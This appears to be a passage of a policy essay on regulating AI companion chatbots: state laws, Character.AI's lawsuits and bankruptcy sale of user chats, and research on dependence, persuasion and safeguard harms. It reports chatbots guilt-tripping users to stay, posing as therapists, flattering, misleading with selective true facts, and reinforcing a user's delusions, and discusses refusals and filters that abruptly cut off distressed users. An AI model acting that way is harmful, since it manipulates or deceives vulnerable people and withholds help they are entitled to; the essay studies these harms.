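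California's three-hour interval between break reminders is long. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports, citing the company's legal filings, that Character.AI's users spend about two hours a day on the platform. A teenager with average use would never see a break reminder, even if she spent those two hours in one sitting. She would see Washington's notice that she is talking to an AI, but experiments give little reason to expect such notices to have much effect.

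Washington's crisis rule could have more effect. In the audit of ChatGPT for Teens, no reply to prompts about eating disorders named a hotline. A similar result in Washington after January could be evidence of a violation, if ChatGPT counts as a companion there. It may well count, because Washington, like California, defines companions by what a system can do, and Gluck notes that this approach may capture general assistants. Oregon's definition is narrower and covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue.

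From July 2027, companies must report to California each year how many crisis referrals they made. Like the total that OpenAI cited in reply to the audit, that number won't show what share of people in crisis got a referral. California would learn more if the law also required a test with a known number of crisis disclosures.

JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their endorsement of SB 243 after legislators adopted amendments that industry representatives had requested, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

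### Knowing a user's age

Most of these protections apply only once a company knows that a user is a minor. A company that avoids finding out may therefore have fewer duties than one that checks. Oregon's "reason to believe" wording reduces that advantage, because it probably requires companies to act on signs of age in a user's behaviour or messages.

The testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 while using accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Repeated statements like these would be good evidence that a company had reason to believe a user was a minor. Under California's wording, the company could argue that it did not know what a user had told its model, and a court would have to decide whether that was true.

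The GUARD Act, a proposed federal law, would set stricter age limits by requiring age verification for AI companion accounts and barring minors from using companions. It would remove companies' incentive to avoid learning users' ages, but adults would have to prove their age before confiding in a companion, exposing them to the errors and privacy risks of age checks.

Responsibility also depends on which company counts as the operator. California's law applies to whoever makes the companion platform available, which in the goodnight example is the small company that rents the model. Under Iowa's *Senate File 2417*, which applies from July 2027, a model's developer isn't liable solely because someone else built a conversational service with it. This approach makes sense when the app's maker wrote "a little clingy" into the system prompt, but less sense when the pleading comes from the model's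 training, which the app's maker can't change.

### Sixteen state laws and no federal one

JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. (Elsewhere it gives 16 as the number of states rather than bills.) Ten of the new laws contain provisions for minors. Part of the reason is a White House executive order that discourages states from regulating AI but exempts child safety, so a state law that bans chatbots from guilt-tripping users is less likely to conflict with the order if it covers only minors.

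Enforcement will be uneven across states. Iowa leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives individuals no right to sue. California lets anyone injured by a violation claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Washington relies on its general consumer protection law, under which private plaintiffs normally need an injury to their business or property, so a teenager's distress may not qualify. JCOTS warns that attorneys general are often understaffed and that no technical agency exists to explain what "reasonable" means.

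The federal Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act had passed the House by August 2026. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and to give minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. The GUARD Act and the SAFE BOTs Act had only been introduced. The SAFE BOTs Act has similar requirements for minors but would also block states from legislating on the same matters, which could put Washington State's longer list of requirements at risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that at the end of November there was still no federal law specifically requiring chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it.

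### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Even where no statute forbids a design, a family can sue after someone has been hurt. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and strengthened his suicidal thoughts (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026). In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

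The company settled Garcia's case and those of other families in January 2026, and the court dismissed hers in October. No court decided whether the product's design had contributed to her son's death. The settlements may have been the best outcome for the families, but they left other companies without a ruling on which features, if any, were defective.

State cases continue. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent and used their emotional disclosures to improve its model. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". It is much easier to prove what Emilie told users, which a transcript shows, than to prove that months of conversation caused a death.

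Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a sworn declaration, its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited high legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable and investors' worries about litigation. He also said that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The lawsuits clearly hurt the company, but it might have failed even without them.

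Two buyers won the auction that followed. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, excluding the app and users' chats. The app, the brand and the AI models would go to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition for over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that this buyer was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI named it as an opening bidder. The judge later made the company reveal that an investment firm called Octave Advisors was behind the buyer.

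The cash from both deals would cover about five months of Character.AI's earlier losses. The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A family that sues later may therefore have to seek money from what remains of the old company, alongside other creditors, while the product continues under a new owner. The threat of damages deters a company less if it can run out of money before paying them.

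### Who gets the conversations

The chats are the most disputed part of the sale. Forty-two attorneys general have objected to it. They say it involves more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and that the data includes records of children's sexual exploitation and users' mental health crises. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) stresses that these are the states' claims and not court findings.

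*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI argues its privacy policy already permits the transfer. But the states' first filing quotes one of the company's chatbots, which posed as a therapist in a test by consumer groups and promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Nobody at the company wrote that sentence, and it wasn't in the privacy policy, but a user in distress is more likely to have read the chatbot's promise than the policy.

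*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the original purchase contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who would advise the court on the data, but one has since been appointed. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company now says that users' data will be transferred only so that they can keep their accounts, and that the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or associated data.

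That exclusion is a real concession, but it covers only minors the company has identified. The chats of a 14-year-old who registered as 20 could be transferred with the adults'. Deleting a child's chats also doesn't remove what a model learned from them. The states have asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data, citing earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, WW International had to destroy any models built with data collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo programme. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone establishes how Character.AI built its models.

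The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December. The states also worry that the new owner could lift Character.AI's voluntary ban on open-ended chats for minors. Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January, would restrict how the characters treat known minors in the state but wouldn't keep minors off the app.

### The cases against OpenAI

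OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits in November 2025, according to JCOTS. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT in a way that leads ordinary consumers to think it has clinical expertise and accuracy. JCOTS's August summary lists no judgment in the Florida case.

Florida's approach avoids the hardest question in the death cases, which is what a conversation did to someone who was already ill. To show that marketing was deceptive, a state has to prove what the company told people and what they would reasonably have understood. But a win might change OpenAI's advertising without changing how ChatGPT replies to a person in crisis.

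### A general duty or a list

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care towards minors and require them to evaluate their products for harm to minors and publish the results. Families could sue companies that had not taken reasonable care. The group's main argument is that companies can drop voluntary protections when they limit growth. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

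Unlike a list, a duty of care can cover tactics legislators didn't think of. Washington's list doesn't include Jessie's hint, but under a duty of care, a company would have to address the hint if its own tests showed that it kept 13-year-olds up until two in the morning. The group also believes that such a law would probably have made OpenAI find and fix the failures in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. That is possible, but OpenAI disputes some of those results, and a required evaluation would detect only the problems it tests for.

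In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) opposes "nebulous" definitions of harm and fears a patchwork of state laws that would be hard to follow and protect few children. Ambrose prefers targeted rules, such as disclosure of paid content, standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, and requirements for conversations about a child's suicidal thoughts. Because families differ, Ambrose also wants parents to have good controls, and praises those in the CHATBOT Act, a bill by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications.

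If a law imposes only a general duty, a company might refuse to discuss anything painful with a teenager because the duty is vague. This would protect the company more than the teenager. Legislators could reduce that risk by naming a few clear violations and applying the general duty to everything else. Parental controls depend on a parent who has time to use them and isn't the person the child is afraid of, and they don't help lonely adults.

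Ambrose also advises against blaming sycophancy for harms it didn't cause. Sycophancy doesn't explain every harm, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues seem reason enough for a law requiring companies to measure it.

Ambrose's best idea for protecting privacy is a "child flag", which a parent would turn on when setting up a child's device. The device would pass the flag to apps, so nobody would have to scan a face or send in a passport. The flag would also make it hard for a company to deny knowing that a user was a minor, which would strengthen laws like Washington's. Because it is optional, it would miss children whose parents never turn it on, or who use someone else's old phone.

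The free-speech objection applies most strongly to bans on what a chatbot may write. The First Amendment may protect a chatbot's output, and it also protects people's right to hear speech that others object to. JCOTS considers it too early to say whether anyone will challenge the state laws on these grounds. It recommends that legislators target design features rather than content, but the two are hard to separate in a chatbot. For example, a chatbot's plea for the user to stay is both a feature that keeps people on the app and content. A rule about crisis protocols or account deletion should be easier to defend than one about praise, because a court can apply it without judging what the chatbot may say.

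JCOTS's own proposals include a "friction-free exit" for users of every age, which would prohibit manipulative features that make leaving a chat harder than staying. Companies could comply without checking anyone's age, and the rule would cover the woman who said goodnight.

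## Harms that design cannot reliably prevent

A company can stop its app from pleading with people who say goodnight, because it can read the plea and remove whatever produces it. Other harms are much harder to design against. Four questions give a rough prediction of which ones:

- Can the product observe the harm?
- Can it tell the harm from acceptable use?
- Does it control the cause?
- Does its maker gain by stopping it?

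A law can change what a maker gains, but it can't give a product sight of what happens in a user's kitchen.

| Harm | Can the product observe it? | Can it tell it from acceptable use? | Does it control the cause? | Does its maker gain by stopping it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plea after a goodbye | Yes | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| Gradual dependence | Only over months | Poorly | Partly | Rarely |
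| Misleading people with true facts | It sees the words | Poorly | If its own model does the persuading | Not if it profits from the result |
| Pressure outside the product | Rarely | Rarely | No | Little |
| Users moving to less guarded apps | It sees only that they left | No | Partly | Yes, but most easily by loosening its safeguards |
| Harm done by safeguards | In part | Poorly | Yes | Sometimes |

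### Gradual dependence

Suppose the woman's companion app never pleads with her again. In January she talks to it for twenty minutes a night, mostly about work. By June she asks it how to answer her sister's texts, and by October she has stopped answering them. A reviewer who read any one of those conversations would find nothing wrong.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one participant described a companion that kept asking her each morning whether she really loved him. The paper also describes a companion that told a user her parents might not understand how much a concert meant to her, which is what a kind friend might say. Drafting a single romantic message is ordinary help, but Sharma and colleagues found people asking Claude for such messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, along with advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. They used each message nearly word for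 word and came straight back for the next.

The best experimental evidence on how dependence develops comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and sought a close relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

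In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people were sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew faster than it did with the cold ones. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern researchers also see in addiction. Discussing personal matters with a warm version, rather than politics with a cold one, produced one extra case of this pattern for every 11 people. The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional health or reduce loneliness.

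The 23% is not a rate of addiction. Many people in that group would have shown the same pattern with a cold version. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

A timer may also measure the wrong thing. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked 114 adults why they used AI and surveyed them again a year later. Stronger motives of every kind predicted problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for most of this link, and frequency of use for much less, even among people who had wanted AI for practical tasks. The sample is small, though, and the questionnaire counts using AI to relieve anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so part of the link may come from the questionnaire itself.

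To catch dependence, then, software would have to follow what each person talks about over months. Suppose it checks every user once a day and wrongly reports a problem in 0.1% of checks on people who are fine. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags such a person at least once in a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31

With a daily check, about 31% of users without a problem would get at least one false alarm a year. The software would probably misjudge the same people repeatedly, such as a novelist who writes about loneliness, so it would flag fewer people more often. A monthly check would reduce the 31% to 1.2%, and a harm that takes months to develop hardly needs a daily check. But even a monthly check requires software to analyse a long record of someone's private life. It would intrude least if it ran on the user's own device and showed the result only to that user.

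Some measures don't depend on detection. Kirk and colleagues' participants gradually came to like the cold versions more, so a developer could make a companion less intense without losing all its users. The developer would have to judge by ratings from the twentieth session, because first-session ratings would favour the warm versions.

Removing a chatbot's memory looks less promising. *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation* (Dignum, Ericson and Tucker, 2025) recommends erasing past chats to prevent emotional continuity, along with daily caps and time limits. But when Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that remembered them, it made little difference to most of the outcomes measured.

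Knox and colleagues suggest giving AI companions a natural ending, like those human relationships have. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left, which was easier on children than a pet that died of neglect. A companion could similarly require less attention from its user over time, but a company that earns money from renewals has little reason to design it that way.

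### Persuasion with true facts

The largest experiments suggest that AI persuades people more by supplying facts and evidence than by studying their weaknesses. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. It compares eight strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's own moral values did worse than having no particular strategy. Giving the model personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points.

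*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. It remained more persuasive even after the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them. The AI normally answered almost instantly in about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

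The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims listeners heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

AI also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, a persuasive model nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

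Requiring a model to tell the truth is an obvious safeguard against manipulation, but only a partial one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. Part of this reduction came from conversations in which the model assembled the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect, mostly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering.

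A companion app could also misinform a user with statements that would each pass a fact-check. If she asks whether she should use the app less, it might reply that in one study, 15 minutes a day with an AI companion relieved loneliness over a week, but not mention the four-week trial in which warm versions brought no benefit.

A filter can't prevent this kind of manipulation by removing facts and arguments, because honest advice needs them too. Detecting paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, requires knowing what the model left out and whether the omission matters to this user. Developers can do better when the conclusion is plainly false. In a later experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of conversations, even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. The rate for three rival models was 88 to 97%. But refusing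 to argue for false conclusions doesn't help when a question has no agreed answer, such as whether a lonely woman should keep her subscription.

Experience with a chatbot doesn't reliably protect people either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the one that was always right. People who get advice about a marriage or a pension rarely find out soon afterwards whether it was right.

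Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in those conversations. This is consistent with the political experiments, since a model can praise someone while also presenting a large number of facts. It suggests that reducing sycophancy may also make a model less able to mislead.

As partial measures, a provider can still forbid hidden sales goals in system prompts, and a model can state the best case against its own recommendation without being asked. Shorter answers would reduce the model's persuasive advantage, but participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues also felt they had learned less from the slowed AI, and someone comparing cancer treatments may want all 37 claims.

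Warnings may help a little more against political persuasion than they did against sycophancy. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes a short notice that a model can have motives beyond accuracy and may present one side selectively. A more specific version also told people which way the researchers had instructed the AI to push them. A consumer product could give the second warning only if its maker disclosed the instruction.

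Time weakens an AI's influence without any change to the product, but slowly. In the debating experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In the 2025 experiments, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If influence on purchases fades at the same rate as influence on political opinions, which nobody has shown, much of it would remain at the end of a 14-day cancellation period.

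### Pressure the product never sees

Suppose an elderly man asks a chatbot to help him write a letter giving his daughter control of his bank account. She is standing behind him and has threatened to stop visiting if he refuses. The chatbot receives a polite, lawful request, identical to one from a man who wants his daughter's help, and because the threat isn't in the text, better detection wouldn't reveal it.

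The product often sees only one side of a dispute. Abusers can exploit this, as in coercive control, but honest users can also leave out the other person's side of a quarrel. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" without having heard from them, and told the user what to do about the relationship. Developers can train a model not to judge an absent person, but training can't supply what that person would have said.

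A user's relatives have even less influence. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a man called Dex, whose marriage ended after his wife said she had begun communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He could not have adjusted her settings or seen what the chatbot told her. He helped found the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people that includes both users and relatives.

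A product can give everyone the information that a person under pressure would need. Whenever someone asks for a document that hands over money or legal authority, the chatbot can explain how to revoke it and suggest discussing it alone with a lawyer. A father who is happy to sign such a document for his daughter spends ten seconds reading this. If she is pressuring him, a bank clerk or lawyer can protect him better by asking her to wait outside.

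### Moving to a less guarded app

A safeguard protects people only while they use a product that has it. Dignum and colleagues concede that users may respond to their proposed limits by switching to providers that have none.

Some users do move to another product. *Technically Love* (2026) examines Reddit discussions in which users of Character.AI and Replika complained of tighter restrictions and recommended apps with looser ones. Several had left a particular platform without giving up intimate AI altogether. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), six interviewees described moving their companions away from ChatGPT because they thought OpenAI was inconsiderate of people like them. Two went to Grok, one each to Claude, Gemini and Le Chat, and one to a model running on a personal computer. So users who leave don't always choose a product with fewer safeguards.

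This evidence doesn't show how many people move. Complaints on Reddit come from those who care most, and six interviewees are too few to estimate a rate. Companies know how many accounts became inactive after a restriction, but they don't know where those users went.

The number matters because enough displacement could cancel a safeguard's benefit. Suppose a safeguard reduces harm among those who stay by a fraction r, and a share d of users move to an app that is k times as harmful as the original was. Total harm falls only if

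d < r ÷ (k − 1 + r)

If a safeguard halves an app's harm to each user who stays, and the users who leave move to an app three times as harmful as the first was before the safeguard, total harm still falls as long as fewer than 20% of users move. Researchers could estimate the share who move by following a panel of consenting companion-app users before and after a restriction. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s would have been a good opportunity for such a study.

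Downloadable models make displacement harder to limit, since no provider can update, monitor or withdraw a copy on someone's laptop. They are also useful to people who want to manipulate others, and safeguards in ChatGPT do not apply to them. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, researchers trained a small open model to choose its most persuasive replies. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

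Companies can at least avoid driving people away needlessly. Few users will leave an app because it says goodnight politely, but many may leave if it suddenly refuses to be affectionate. App stores and payment companies can set minimum standards for every companion app they handle, which reduces the reward for being the least careful. Neither can do much about a downloaded model, so the remaining protection depends on banks, messaging services and the people around the user.

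### When the safeguard does the harm

A company may be unable to prevent all the harm its safeguards cause, even though it controls them, because a change that protects one user can take something important from another.

In 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt that theirs had become someone else. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research by De Freitas and colleagues that linked the change to mourning and worse mental health. It then examines 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, bans and changes of model. Reddit posts showed immediate rises in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. The reaction was generally worse when a change removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

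The study's method probably exaggerates the typical reaction. Apart from cases where a companion disappeared entirely, it included only changes that users had visibly objected to. Reddit posts also show what a community is talking about, and indifferent users had no reason to post. The rise in suicidal expression is still serious enough that a company should plan for it before making a change.

GPT-4o is the best-known case. OpenAI brought it back in August 2025, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Some of the anger was about a safeguard that routed sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which could replace the user's chosen model mid-conversation. An attached user could feel that her companion had left just as she became upset.

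The posts don't establish that retiring GPT-4o was wrong, because people who use a protest hashtag already oppose the decision. OpenAI also said GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. The retirement may have helped some users and hurt others, but no published study has compared the two groups. Losing a model is clearly a common worry among the most attached users, however. Changes of model took up about 17% of the discussion in the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025).

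Bans also do less obvious harm. Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?* points out that Character.AI's ban for under-18s also ended playful and creative experiments. A teenager who used the characters to try out dialogue for a story lost access to them, as did one who talked to them until three in the morning.

Refusals can also hurt users. When someone describes an assault, a word can trigger a filter, and the chatbot switches from conversation to a standard notice. Users who are attached to a chatbot may take a change of tone personally. *From Reliance to Overreliance* quotes one who wrote to a companion, "I feel like you're not listening, and I'm completely heartbroken." A model can decline a request and still continue the conversation, and developers can test for this by reading what comes after the refusal.

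For larger changes, advance notice seems to help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who knew that an AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than those cut off suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. A planned goodbye may also help. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their AI. Few felt worse afterwards, though about 16% of those with the coldest version did. However, four weeks with a research chatbot is a milder test than several years with a companion.

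In the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?*, De Freitas suggests trying updates first on people who are less invested in the app, such as those on the free version. This would catch an update that everyone dislikes, but it would reveal less about grief over a change to the app, because these users are the least likely to feel it.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) proposes archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship to a new one. These would soften the loss of a model, but a companion that users can take with them is also easier to move to an app with fewer safeguards. An archive that users can only read, not talk to, avoids this problem but gives them less.

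### The right to choose a companion

Many adults know they are talking to an AI, enjoy it and resent a company deciding that they shouldn't. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) accepted intervention when someone is suicidal, but objected to guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Another suspected that companies talk of protecting users from themselves when they really want to cut costs.

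The benefits these people report are plausible. Besides short-term relief from loneliness, De Freitas describes evidence that having a companion softens the hurt of rejection by other people. Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit, but they assigned an AI to a cross-section of British adults, most of whom hadn't sought one out. A widower who seeks out a companion might gain more from it, or come to depend on it more. He has the right to choose one either way, just as people can take up a hobby without having to prove that it improves their health.

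The strongest argument for protection is that the product helps create the desire it satisfies. After using a warm version for four weeks, people were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The demand a company cites to defend its design is therefore partly a result of that design. But friends, choirs and football clubs also make people want more of them, so this argument can't justify a ban by itself.

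Knox and colleagues more usefully distinguish what someone wants now from what she wants to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop, and handing her one serves only the first wish. In a companion app, session limits that the user sets herself serve the longer-term wish. If she says that two hours a night suits her, the company has little right to overrule her.

On the autonomy view, an adult may choose affection, romance and long evenings with an AI companion. The company still may not use guilt or deception to keep her using it, because both interfere with the choice this view is meant to protect. It also owes her fair notice before it changes or withdraws a companion it encouraged her to love.

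The argument for usage limits is weakest for people whose judgement is failing, who may be the last to accept one. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent part of 2025 believing ChatGPT's claims that he had discovered mathematics capable of breaking encryption. According to Michigan Public, he telephoned government authorities to warn them. He would probably have seen a time limit as an obstacle to urgent work. He began to doubt the claims when nobody responded, and stopped believing them after he took them to Gemini, which eventually told him they were impossible.
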